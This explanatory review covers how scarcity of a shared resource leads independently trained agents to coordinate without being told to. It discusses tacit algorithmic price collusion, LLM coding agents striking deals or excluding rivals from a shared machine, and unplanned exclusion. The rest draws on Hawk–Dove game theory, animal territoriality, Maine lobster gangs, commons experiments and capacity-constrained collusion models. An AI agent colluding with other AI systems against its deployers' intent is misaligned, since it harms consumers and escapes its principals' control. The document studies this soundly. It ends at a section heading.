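# Resource scarcity as a source of unintended coordination among independently trained agents

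## What do scarcity, independent training and unintended coordination mean?

Agents that compete for a limited resource sometimes coordinate as if they had agreed to. Pricing programs hold prices above the competitive level, robots keep to separate areas of the floor, and software agents take turns on a machine or shut one agent out, although the people who deployed them did not ask for this. In other settings, the agents fail to coordinate and overload the resource or use it up. Economists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this, often under different names.

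A recent experiment combines scarcity, independent training and unintended coordination. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming jobs and one shared machine for running code, which only one agent could use at a time. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and its executable, the runnable file without the source code. Running that file was the only way to learn what the program did, so time on the machine limited how far an agent could get. Each agent had a private deadline, 25 minutes in the basic version, and 1,000 credits to bid for time. The researchers told the agents to decide who used the machine mainly by the bids. Agents running on newer models added other rules, such as breaking ties by task number.

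The outcome can also be worse. Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had agents on a joint project claim tasks through a shared file that each had to lock before editing. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and that twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three.

### Agents, policies and equilibria

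In this field, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a pricing program, a robot or a language model with tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes AI agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) represents a policy as a function from the agent's history to probabilities over its possible actions. For example, a policy might be to ask for the machine with 50% probability if nobody used it last round.

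Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error, making actions that earn more reward more likely. Pricing researchers mostly use a simple form called Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each action in each situation and updates the matching entry whenever it tries an action. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), the sellers choose among 15 prices and remember only the last pair of prices, so each table covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations. A language-model agent is a large language model that takes repeated actions through tools or structured replies. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, so its policy comes from earlier training, the prompt, and any history or notes it carries between rounds.

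A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In the two-seller market just mentioned, each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers met only once, both would charge about 1.473 in equilibrium, while a price of about 1.925 would maximise their joint profit. At the higher price either seller could gain by undercutting. The one-shot equilibrium serves as the competitive benchmark, and a collusion index places the observed average price between the two:

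CI = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

On this scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Pairs of sellers that had learned together averaged about 0.67, or a price near 1.78.

In a repeated game, the same agents play round after round and can react to earlier rounds. Repetition creates additional equilibria, because a seller that gains by undercutting its rival now may lose more later when the rival responds. High prices can then be stable even though they are not an equilibrium when the game is played only once.

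### Four kinds of scarcity

A resource is scarce when total demand for it would exceed what is available, per round or over time, if it were free. The definition assumes a free resource because a high enough price would reduce demand and make any shortage seem to disappear.

The simplest form of scarcity is a fixed capacity per round. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), N agents each decide every round whether to request one unit from a system that can supply C. Unused capacity is lost, as with bandwidth or electricity, and a round in which requests exceed C is an overload. The capacity ratio C/N, the units available per round divided by the number of agents who want one, measures how scarce the resource is. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of seven electric cars, where the ratio is 0.29 with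 two charging stations and 0.71 with five. Lin ran into this kind of limit when hundreds of agents compiled code on one machine and the disk could not read and write fast enough for all of them.

When a stock regrows, as fish and pasture do, the amount agents leave behind determines how much they will find later. If a stock of 100 units grows by a tenth each round, the agents can take ten units a round forever. If they take eleven, the stock shrinks, slowly at first and then faster. Shared fisheries are the textbook example of a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep users out and each unit taken leaves less for others.

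Inventory for sale works differently because the sellers own the scarce resource. An airline, for example, has a fixed number of seats on a flight and can't add more before departure. Prices can rise without any coordination because buyers outbid one another for the remaining seats. Economists call the result a scarcity rent, the high price that limited supply produces even under full competition. A test for collusion among such sellers therefore has to compare their prices with competitive prices under the same supply limit. Whether limited capacity also makes collusion easier is a separate question.

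Another kind of resource is a slot that one agent uses at a time, like the machine in the opening case. Here, order and duration matter as well as quantity. Huang and colleagues had three agents share one graphics processor. Each needed ten hours, in one unbroken block of six and another of four, and the cheap period lasted twenty hours. Together they needed thirty hours, so an agent's place in the queue determined whether it could afford to finish. The capacity ratio doesn't capture most of this, because five agents on one machine have a C/N of 0.2 whether a slot lasts a minute or an hour.

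### Two meanings of "independently trained"

Researchers use this phrase for two different situations. In the first, independent learners each learn from their own reward, in the same environment and at the same time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. The agents affect each other only through the consequences of their actions. When agent A updates its policy, the best response for agent B changes, so the same action in the same situation gives B a different reward than before. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this by its usual name, the moving target problem. The sellers studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained together for two million steps, and by the end each seller's policy was largely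 a product of the other's.

Separately trained agents, by contrast, first meet in use, so they cannot have adjusted to each other during training. Examples include pricing software that two shops buy from different vendors, and delivery robots from two manufacturers. Experimental economists draw a similar line between "partners", who play together throughout, and "strangers". Findings about partners should not be assumed to hold for strangers, because the difference can be large. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their sellers and paired them with sellers from other training runs, the collusion index dropped from 0.669 to 0.134.

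Many copies of one model fit neither description well. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so one expensive training run can serve millions of instances. Two copies may never have interacted in training, but they have the same weights and will tend to respond alike to the same prompt and history. This similarity can help them avoid conflict. An agent in Kumar and colleagues' experiment defended ranking by task number as "the only rule every reasoning block can replicate without coordination". Because the task numbers differed, agents that reasoned identically could end up in different places, but without any such difference they would all go to the same place at once.

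### What the agents can end up doing

| Outcome | Meaning | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | Prices or shares better for the sellers than the competitive benchmark, sustained without an agreement | Prices stay high with no contact between the sellers |
| Territoriality | Stable use of separate parts of a resource, kept by defence or by mutual avoidance | Each robot works its own area and rarely crosses into another |
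| Exclusion | Behaviour that keeps particular agents from a resource they could otherwise use | The same agents go without, round after round |
| Turn-taking | Use of a resource in a recurring order | Access rotates and requests seldom collide |
| Overload | Requests exceed capacity in a round | Crowding, delays, failed requests |
| Depletion | Use outruns regrowth until little is left | Falling yields, then none |

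Turn-taking often rests on a convention, a self-enforcing rule such as "first come, first served" that settles who gets what. Under Huang and colleagues' formal test, exclusion occurs when a group takes nearly all the capacity over some period while at least one outsider gets less than the minimum it needs to finish its task. Motive is not part of the test, so an agent can be excluded because others have teamed up against it or merely because it started last in the queue.

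The definition of tacit collusion is disputed. The economist Joseph Harrington reserves "collusion" for strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices up and punish it for cutting them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes his definition but adopts a broader one based on prices alone. A seller with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, so it cannot collude in Harrington's sense. Such sellers can still reach high prices, which *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) calls "spurious". The table uses the broader definition, so the mechanism has to be established case by case.

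Coordination is "unintended" if the people who build and deploy the agents did not intend it. This includes explicit bargains that language-model agents can strike with one another without their owners asking for them. Unintended coordination is not necessarily harmful. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the designers wanted. Agents may fail to cooperate where cooperation was the aim, or cooperate where it was not, as in a market. Kumar and colleagues note that when two bidders regularly alternate, the pattern resembles bid rotation, in which supposed competitors take turns winning. But the same arrangement could be a sensible way for coding agents to share one company's machine.

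### Correlation is not yet coordination

Suppose three agents share one unit per round, and each asks for it a third of the time. Average demand is then exactly one. If each agent rolls its own die, two or more ask in 7 rounds out of 27, an overload rate of 25.9%, which Mori and Johnson use as a baseline. If all three react in the same way to one shared signal, either everybody asks or nobody does: a third of rounds overload and the rest go to waste. If they take turns, overload never happens. The variance of total demand A captures the difference:

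Var(A) = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here p is the probability that an agent asks, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. In the three cases ρ is 0, 1 and −½, which gives variances of ⅔, 2 and 0. Mori and Johnson argue that language models tend towards the bad case, ρ = 1, because they reason similarly about the same recent history, which pushes ρ above zero. Some unpredictability protects the system by making agents less likely to choose alike.

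Matching behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of coordination. Agents coordinate when their actions fit together because each has adjusted to the others, in training or from round to round. If they act alike because they share a model, a prompt or a news feed, their behaviour is only correlated. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes one way to tell the two apart. Groups of agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical strategies made the total swing back and forth, so agents had to compensate for one another to succeed. Riedl then shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another. This preserved each agent's own habits but removed any alignment between agents, so any structure that remained did not come from coordination.

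Some pricing cases are harder to classify. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that when two algorithms learn side by side, their profit estimates can become statistically linked, and that this link can sustain collusive prices. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model that rules out both explicit and tacit collusion, yet both sellers still drift up to collusive prices from time to time before competition resumes. An outsider who saw only the high-price episodes could easily mistake the sellers for a cartel.

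### Three tests

To show that a shortage caused a pattern, researchers need an abundance control, which is a run of the same experiment with the shortage removed. Kumar and colleagues changed budgets, deadlines and memory but always used five agents and one machine, so the standing deals they observed might require a shortage or might appear whenever such models deal with each other for long enough. Johnson varied capacity from one unit to six for seven agents, and the ranking of simple and sophisticated populations reversed when the ratio of capacity to agents (C/N) was about 0.5. This is good evidence that the degree of scarcity matters in this game, but the range did not include seven units, where there would be no overload even if every agent turned up. The standard pricing experiment has no shortage condition, since its sellers can serve any number of customers. Prices rise anyway, so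 collusion does not require a supply limit.

Coordinated behaviour may be learned, prompted or programmed. Johnson's agents split into opposing "tribes", usually of three, three and one, because code outside the language models tracked each agent's loyalty to its group and moved it to a better match when loyalty fell too low. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups through interaction alone. Prompts can also encourage coordination. When Huang and colleagues gave three AI sellers only the rules and the goal of maximising profit, one run in five met their criterion for collusion; with an added persona that stressed patience and long-term reward, three in five did. Those numbers are tiny, but they make it hard to attribute the collusion to the market alone. Language models make the source of a behaviour harder still to identify because they start with rules learned from human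 text, so an agent that proposes "shortest job first" may be repeating a scheduling textbook.

One test for coordination is whether the pattern responds when one agent deviates. In pricing studies, researchers force one seller to cut its price for a single period and watch its rival. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that the rival cut its price too, after which both prices recovered, and they interpreted this as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the price drop in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs of sellers. But a forced price *rise* set off the same drop in 960 of them, which is unexpected for a rule that deters undercutting. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, whatever had disturbed them. The single-period cut was rarely profitable, but a seller that responded optimally to its partner's fixed policy could have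 earned 17.5% more on average.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, interprets the evidence as more supportive of punishment. With a more advanced learning method, 36% of simulations ended in punishments that made single-period deviations unprofitable, and Frick treats the high prices there as mutual best responses. The result deserves weight, but single-period cuts were mostly unprofitable in the other experiment too, and the longer plan was the profitable one. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can persist without punishment, so a test that looks for retaliation can miss sellers that keep prices high without it. When agents divide territory or take turns, the equivalent experiment is to remove one agent, or make it skip its turn, and see whether the others take its place.

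## Why would rivals settle into territories or turns without agreeing to?

Animals can't negotiate, yet they settle many disputes over food, mates and space without a serious fight. Biologists explain this with games in which each animal follows a rule of behaviour, and rules that lead to more offspring become more common over the generations. Because the explanation requires neither language nor foresight, it can also apply to agents that learn by trial and error, with rewards taking the place of offspring.

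### The Hawk–Dove game

The biologist John Maynard Smith and his co-author George Price applied this approach to animal fights in 1973. Maynard Smith and Parker developed the version relevant here in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). Two animals want something that only one can have. Each can fight until one of them retreats or gets hurt, or it can display and retreat if the other attacks. Biologists call the first behaviour Hawk and the second Dove. Suppose an animal gains V = 2 if it wins and loses D = 6 if it is beaten in a fight. If both fight, each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 6, an average of −2.

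| Average payoff to an animal that... | if its rival fights | if its rival displays |
|---|---|---|
| fights | −2 | 2 |
| displays | 0 | 1 |

If every animal displayed, a lone fighter would earn 2 per encounter while the others earned 1 from each other. If every animal fought, a lone displayer would earn 0 while the others lost 2. The population settles where the two choices pay the same. With p as the chance that a rival fights, this requires

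−2p + 2(1 − p) = 1 − p

which gives p = ⅓, or V/D in general. Each animal then averages 0.67 per encounter. It would average 1 if nobody fought, but both animals fight in one encounter out of nine, and those fights account for the difference.

This is a Nash equilibrium, but biologists look for something slightly stricter, an evolutionarily stable strategy, which a rare newcomer cannot displace. Either the newcomer does worse than the established strategy when facing the established strategy, or it does equally well there but worse when facing another newcomer.

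If the animals can see which of them arrived first, they can all follow the rule "fight if owner, yield if intruder". An animal that is the owner in half its encounters then gets 2 in those and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1 and never gets hurt. An animal that breaks the rule while the others follow it does worse. If it always fights, it still gets 2 as owner but averages −2 as intruder because the owners fight back, so its overall average is 0. If it always displays, it averages 0.5.

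Arriving first need not make the owner stronger or the prize more valuable to it. Maynard Smith and Parker doubt that any real difference between animals is so irrelevant, but they analyse this case to show that a label alone can settle a contest if both sides can recognise it. The reverse rule, "yield if owner, fight if intruder", also gives a payoff of 1 and is stable. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), give the social spider *Oecibus civitas* as an example. Such cases should be rare when owners have more to gain than intruders. Maynard Smith and Parker show that, in a waiting contest with this difference, a population that initially ignores ownership would evolve towards the ordinary rule, not its reverse.

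Turn-taking fits the same theory, because "who had it last" is also a label. Two agents that meet repeatedly can follow the rule "whoever had it last time yields", and each then gets 2 every second round. Under the opposite rule, "whoever had it last time keeps it", one agent gets 2 every round and the other gets nothing. The excluded agent would average 0.67 a round with no rule, but it loses 2 on average if it starts a fight over one round. Exclusion can therefore persist even if neither agent intended it. It is less secure than turn-taking, though, if a single victory makes the intruder the new owner. Ten rounds of ownership are worth 20, which justifies risking a loss of 6 in a fight.

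Either rule works, so separate populations can settle on different ones. If an agent from a population where owners win meets one from a population where intruders win, both fight when the first agent is the owner, and both yield when the second is. They average −0.5, which is worse than having no convention.

### How scarcity can create the owner rule and then destroy it

In this game, V is what an animal gains by winning compared with walking away. In Maynard Smith and Parker's example, an animal can fight for a territory or retreat and look for another. V is close to zero if good territories are empty nearby, and it rises as these alternatives disappear. The table below keeps the harm from losing a fight at 6.

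| V | Chance that each animal fights, without the owner rule | Average payoff without the rule | Average payoff with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 in 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 in 6 | 0.42 | 2.50 |
| 8 | always | 1.00 | rule no longer stable |

Scarcity raises the value of the resource, V, and at first this makes the rule that intruders yield to owners more useful. Without the rule, animals fight more often as V rises, so the benefit of having it grows with the square of V. That benefit is V²/2D, where D is the harm from losing a fight. But the rule fails once V exceeds D, because an intruder that challenges an owner gets (V − D)/2 on average, against 0 for yielding. With D = 6 and V = 8, challenging yields an average of 1, so intruders fight. Everyone then averages 1 per encounter, the same as under the owner rule when V was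 only 2.

This collapse depends on a limit to how much a fighter can lose. Maynard Smith and Parker also analyse waiting contests, which are closer to programs that keep retrying for the same machine. Whoever holds out longer wins, and both lose the time they spend waiting. With no owner rule, the animals' patience varies at random around an average of V, and on average the waiting uses up the entire value of the prize. With the rule, owners are prepared to wait longer than the prize is worth, and intruders leave at once. The rule stays stable however large V becomes, because the owners' patience can grow too. Whether severe scarcity breaks a convention therefore depends on the kind of contest.

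The label also has to be clear. Maynard Smith and Parker expect serious fights to return when the contestants have imperfect information about the difference between them. If two agents following the owner rule both conclude that they arrived first, both will fight.

### When is a territory worth defending?

In the Hawk–Dove game, ownership costs nothing until an intruder turns up. Holding a territory is more demanding, since the owner has to patrol it and chase others away. The ornithologist Jerram Brown built this cost into a general theory. Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, treats competition as a supply smaller than the optimum for all the animals that use it, which is scarcity under another name. Competition favours aggression, but only over things that are "economically defendable". An animal has to gain more from exclusive use than it spends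 on defence in time, energy and risk of injury:

intake with exclusive use − intake when sharing > cost of defence

Brandt's cormorant, a seabird of the Pacific coast, defends a few feet around its nest but no feeding area, because it catches its food at sea, where it could not keep others away. Brown argues that this bird will not evolve a feeding territory, however scarce the fish become. A male sage grouse might be able to guard a patch of food, but the effort would be wasted because food is not in short supply during the breeding season. Males instead compete for mates on small display grounds.

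Defending an area may not be worth the effort when food is plentiful, because an animal loses almost nothing by sharing it. The same is true when food is very scarce, because an area big enough to live on may take too long to patrol, and many hungry intruders make it even harder to defend. Defence should therefore be most common when food is moderately abundant. It should also be more common where supply is predictable, because an animal that spends effort defending an area today needs to find food there tomorrow. In 1978 the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied this reasoning to human foragers and expected territories where food is dense and predictable.

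Gill and Wolf (1979), in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, compared the nectar losses of males with and without territories as they fed on a flowering mint in Kenya's Rift Valley. They marked up to 100 flower heads in plots of 50 square metres, recorded every visit for four hours in the morning, and used the rate at which flowers refill to calculate how much nectar each bird lost to earlier visitors. Territorial males lost 8% of the nectar available to them, while males without territories lost at least 36%. Gill and Wolf estimated that these losses made territorial males feed 17% longer each day and the others 72% longer.

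These figures are weaker evidence of a territory's effect than they seem, because the two groups mostly come from different years. Gill and Wolf collected most of the territorial data in 1973, when it was dry and flowers were scarce. In 1975 there were more rain and more flowers, and the birds mostly left the flowers undefended. That change in behaviour is better evidence, since the theory predicts it. In 1975 males got 2.7 microlitres of nectar from each undefended flower. According to Gill and Wolf's earlier model, a defended flower would have had to yield 4.0 microlitres to justify spending 2% of the time on defence, and 5.5 to justify 3%. The flowers held 4.4 on average, but even territorial birds lose some nectar, so a defended flower would have yielded about 4.0 and defence would have broken even at best.

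Conditions also varied within a season, and some birds did set up territories when undefended flowers yielded only 1 to 1.5 microlitres. When yields inside a territory fell below 2 microlitres, the owner was usually about to abandon it. Scarcity seems to have led birds both to set up territories and to abandon them, although the study was not designed to find the yield at which birds do either.

Economic defendability theory fits human foragers less well. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, compared four Bushman groups of southern Africa and found that the most territorial group lived where resources were sparsest and most variable, the opposite of what is usually expected. *An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* (2014) used a large ethnographic database and found that dense populations, a diet rich in fish, and warfare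 each made territorial ownership more likely. Economic defendability and the study's rival model both predict these patterns, so the patterns can't show which model is right. Parker, Parker and Codding (2019), in *When to defend?*, call the theory powerful but incomplete and consider a resource's profitability as well as its abundance.

One complication is that people can keep outsiders away without patrolling a border. They can also control who belongs to the group, and Maine lobster fishers do both.

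### Lobster grounds in Maine

Catching lobsters in Maine requires a state licence and, unofficially, acceptance by a harbour gang, the group of boats that works from one harbour. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (Waring and Acheson, 2017) describes gangs of eight to about fifty boats, each claiming an area that is usually smaller than 100 square miles. Members warn intruders first, then illegally damage or destroy their traps, and the victims often retaliate in kind.

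The grounds are economically defendable in Brown's sense. Adult lobsters move no more than about 32 kilometres in a year, so a gang that holds an area also holds most of the animals in it. How strongly a gang defends an area depends on how hard it is to defend. Around most mainland harbours, the sense of ownership is strong near the harbour and fades with distance. Island gangs, which are smaller and more tightly knit, defend sharp outer boundaries that members know to the yard.

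The timing suggests that scarcity was a cause. While few people caught lobsters, exclusive grounds had no value. Later, fishers in small unpowered boats used the water next to their own land, alone or with relatives and neighbours. Competition in crowded harbours made these small plots unworkable, and around 1900 the gangs emerged. In the 1920s, engines extended everyone's range, which brought neighbouring gangs into conflict and led them to reinforce their boundaries. However, this history has no comparison case where grounds stayed plentiful. Technology and the size of the industry also changed along with the pressure on the grounds, and Waring and Acheson concede that there is very little information on how the first territories formed.

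*Capturing the Commons*, a study of how the territories have changed, describes the same process happening more recently further offshore. Fishers used larger boats to reach waters that several harbours had shared or nobody had fished. Those who found productive spots first occupied them for long periods and later defended them against others. They also invented "traditional" boundaries that gave them more of the best ground, and these claims of long use were useful enough to be worth disputing. On this account, the borders are a by-product of fights over access, with conservation a secondary concern, and they could exist without anyone agreeing to them.

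Conflicts between gangs can last for years. Around 1960, fishers from upper Muscongus Bay moved into the mouth of the bay in autumn and winter. After a long period of trap cutting, they won a share of the area, which became mixed ground. Near Monhegan Island, intruders and islanders destroyed a lot of gear, and one island boat was sunk. These episodes resemble the Hawk–Dove game when the prize outweighs the damage from a fight, but nobody measured either quantity, so the parallel is only suggestive.

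Members of a gang coordinate by radio, and at least two island gangs hold frequent formal meetings where they decide, among other things, who will repel intruders. The territories are still largely unplanned between gangs. *The precursors of governance in the Maine lobster fishery* (Wilson, Yan and Wilson, 2007) models how the groups themselves could form. Its simulated fishers race to find lobsters first and interfere with each other by cutting traps. In the model, adapting to one another by trial and error is enough for them to organise into groups, though this is only the groundwork for rules about fishing.

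### Hardin's problem inside the territory

Keeping outsiders away does not stop insiders from overfishing. From the 1950s, most harbour gangs suffered from what Waring and Acheson call trap escalation. One member set more traps to catch more lobsters, the others followed, and they all ended up with more work, more tangled gear and fewer lobsters per trap.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this kind of problem famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons". Suppose ten herders share a pasture. One more cow is worth 1 to its owner but takes grazing worth 2 from the group, or 0.2 from each herder. The owner gains 0.8 overall and buys the cow. If all ten do this, each gains 1 from their own cow and loses 2 from the ten extra cows, so everyone is worse off even though each purchase made sense for the buyer. A rule about *who* gets the resource was enough in the Hawk–Dove game, but the herders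 need a rule about *how much* each of them takes, and each gains by breaking it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that the tragedy is avoidable. She documented communities that had long managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems by making their own rules and monitoring one another. Four of the lobster islands made similar rules in the 1970s, limiting how many traps each member could set. All four already defended sharp boundaries, and their members knew each other well. The three with smaller gangs found it easier to limit traps than the fourth, Swan's Island, which had more fishers to coordinate.

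Larger groups had much more trouble. Bills for a statewide trap limit failed in 17 consecutive legislatures, partly because fishers in the northeast wanted a limit of 400 traps and those in the south wanted 1,600. In 1995 a new law divided the coast into seven zones and let licence holders in each zone pass certain rules by a two-thirds vote. Within three years every zone had voted for a limit of 600 to 800 traps. Maine's fishers came to hold separate grounds by fighting over access, but they limited each person's use by meeting and voting.

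### Dividing up a resource in the laboratory

In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) looked for territories (TURFs are territorial use rights in fisheries) under controlled conditions. Participants harvested a renewable resource in real time over three rounds. The resource was spread out in space, and anyone could harvest any part of it throughout. Without communication, groups quickly and persistently depleted the resource. When they could talk face to face between rounds, they made informal arrangements to divide up the space and slow down the harvest.

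Participants in the experiment could have divided the space into territories without communicating, because each could see it and take a part of it, but this was not enough to save the resource. However, they had no way to fence off an area, so they had little means of defending one. In a similar experiment by Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, participants could pay to replace open access with private property, and half of them wanted exclusive use enough to do so.

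In all 24 laboratory experiments that tested communication up to 2021, groups managed a shared resource better when their members could communicate. Members agreed on limits, divided the resource, and scolded those who broke the rules. In an experiment that Janssen, Ostrom and two colleagues published in 2010, communication improved the harvest, and the improvement lasted after the groups could no longer communicate. The power to impose costly fines did not improve the harvest.

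### What happens when the resource shrinks

Few experiments have varied scarcity itself, and their results conflict. Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2008) had students harvest a regrowing resource that was either smaller or larger than the amount the group could safely take. The students adjusted to the shortage, and their harvests were roughly the largest that would keep the resource alive for all 20 periods. Yet abundant resources were no more likely to survive than scarce ones, perhaps because abundance made the students less careful.

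Shortage had a worse effect on farmers in rural Colombia. Blanco, Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas (2015) cut the size of a shared pool during the game. Moderate cuts changed little, but farmers took more from the pool after large and lasting ones. The increase became statistically significant only after more than ten rounds. Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015) had farmers take water in order, as along an irrigation canal. In one condition the supply rose from 20 units to 60 and then 100, with four rounds at each level, and in the other it fell in the same steps. Farmers at the top of the canal took more just after scarcity than just after plenty. A shortage may therefore affect behaviour after it has ended.

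There are only three such studies, so the difference could come from the participants, who were students in one study and farmers in the other two, or from whether the same groups experienced the change. Experiments on regrowth are more consistent. Pavitt and colleagues (2005) compared a resource that grew by 20% between rounds with one that grew by 50%. At the slower rate, groups earned a smaller share of what they could have earned sustainably and divided their earnings less equally.

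Uncertainty about the size of a shared resource makes the problem worse. In a request game, each player asks for an amount from a shared pool. If the pool covers all the requests, everyone gets what they asked for, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Players ask for more when they know only that the pool holds between, for example, 100 and 900 units than when they know its size. All 16 experiments that tested this found that uncertainty led to overuse. An agent that cannot see how much capacity is left therefore has a harder problem than one facing a known shortage.

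### Is trial and error enough?

Request games also provide the best laboratory evidence that people can divide a resource without talking. These games are related to the attendance game that researchers now give to language-model agents. In all nine experiments where players made requests one after another, earlier players asked for more and later ones for less. Part of this difference could come from the advantage of going earlier, since later players may have to fit their requests to what is left.

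Rapoport, Budescu and Suleiman (1993) removed the advantage of moving first by telling players their position but not what earlier players had requested, so later players had nothing to react to. Position still determined the shares, and players expected each other to follow the order. This is about as close as an experiment with people has come to Maynard Smith and Parker's pure label. But the order mostly changed who got what and had little effect on the group's total requests, so it did little to prevent overload.

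Players who receive less under such a rule can sometimes put pressure on the others. In a request game, the last player can ask for too much and wipe out everyone's payoff. Suleiman, Rapoport and Budescu (1996) kept players in the same known positions for several rounds, and the threat from later players was enough to weaken the "first come, most served" rule and make the shares more equal.

Some evidence suggests that people can also learn restraint through play. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of participants competed to extract a resource in continuous time. Their play settled into a variety of steady states, and rules of thumb kept the resource at about the level of the best equilibrium. Whether participants played aggressively depended on the initial stock. Restraint is easier with two people, though, because each can attribute any unexpected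 loss to the other. In a larger group, a player who sees the stock fall does not know whom to respond to.

Ostrom's position and the case for trial and error therefore apply to different parts of the problem. Trial and error can settle who goes first or who fishes where, since breaking such a convention hurts whoever breaks it, at least while the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the prize. Limits on total use are harder to reach this way because each user gains by exceeding them. In most of the evidence from people, groups kept to a limit only after their members had talked.

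Even conventions that form without talking may partly depend on earlier talk, because people arrive at an experiment already knowing about queues and property. In *TURFS in the lab*, participants who had experience of a private-property experiment made more effective rules, but they largely copied the system they knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well and invented a wider variety of rules. Simulated learners that start without this knowledge are a cleaner test of what trial and error can do alone, and some of them also come to hold territories.

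## Does limited capacity make it easier for sellers to collude?

When rival sellers all charge a high price, each can gain by undercutting the others, just as each herder can gain by exceeding a shared limit on grazing. The high price can still last if each seller expects to lose more from its rivals' retaliation than it gains by undercutting them.

A seller that is short of stock gains little by undercutting its rivals, because it can't serve many extra customers. But if its rivals are short of stock too, it also loses little when they retaliate, because they can't take many customers from it. A small model shows how these two effects balance.

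### Three sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make. In every round, 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to $1. They go to the cheapest seller first, and to the next cheapest when that one sells out. Each seller can supply k units per round, and everyone sees all the prices. This is a simple case of the model that *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) uses to study mergers.

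If all the sellers charge $1 and share the buyers equally, each earns $100/n per round. A seller that charges slightly less sells as much as it can for one round, which is the smaller of k and 100 units. After that, the sellers compete as if each round were the only one. If the other n − 1 sellers can serve all 100 buyers between them, competition drives the price to zero. If they can't, they leave 100 − (n − 1)k buyers unserved. A seller can always earn $(100 − (n − 1)k) by charging those buyers $1 each, and this is also what it earns on average in the one-shot equilibrium.

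How much the later losses matter depends on δ, the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. An income of x in every round is worth x/(1 − δ) in total. Comparing the two totals and multiplying through by 1 − δ shows that collusion holds if

100/n ≥ (1 − δ) · min(k, 100) + δ · max(0, 100 − (n − 1)k)

With three sellers and k = 60, for example, any two can serve the whole market, so the last term is zero. The condition becomes 33.3 ≥ 60(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 0.44. The next table gives the results for other capacities.

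| Capacity of each of three sellers | One-time gain from undercutting | Loss in each later round | Lowest δ that sustains a price of $1 | Average price without collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.67 | $0 |
| 60 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 0.44 | $0 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 0.33 | $0 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0.33 | $0.60 |
| 34 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.33 | $0.96 |
| 33 | none | none | no collusion needed | $1 |

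With three sellers, collusion gets easier as capacity falls from 100 to 50. The temptation to cheat shrinks, while the punishment stays as severe as possible because two sellers can still serve everyone and leave the third with no profit. Below 50, the punishment weakens too, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly, so the threshold stays at 1/n. With two sellers, the effects cancel as soon as capacity falls below 100, because a single rival can then no longer serve everyone. The threshold is therefore 0.5 at every capacity above 50.

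The model assumes that the sellers are equally patient, that the rounds never end and that everyone notices a price cut before the next round. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in a two-seller model that collusion lasts only if both sellers are patient enough.

The thresholds are more useful for comparing markets than for predicting the outcome in any one. If R is the interest rate per round, then δ = 1/(1 + R), so even the strictest threshold in the table corresponds to an interest rate of 50% per round. Sellers that change prices daily would easily meet it at any capacity. Meeting the threshold makes collusion possible but doesn't explain how sellers would come to collude. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, acknowledge that theory explains little about how a particular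 industry comes to coordinate. Experiments with learning algorithms study that process directly.

### High prices without collusion

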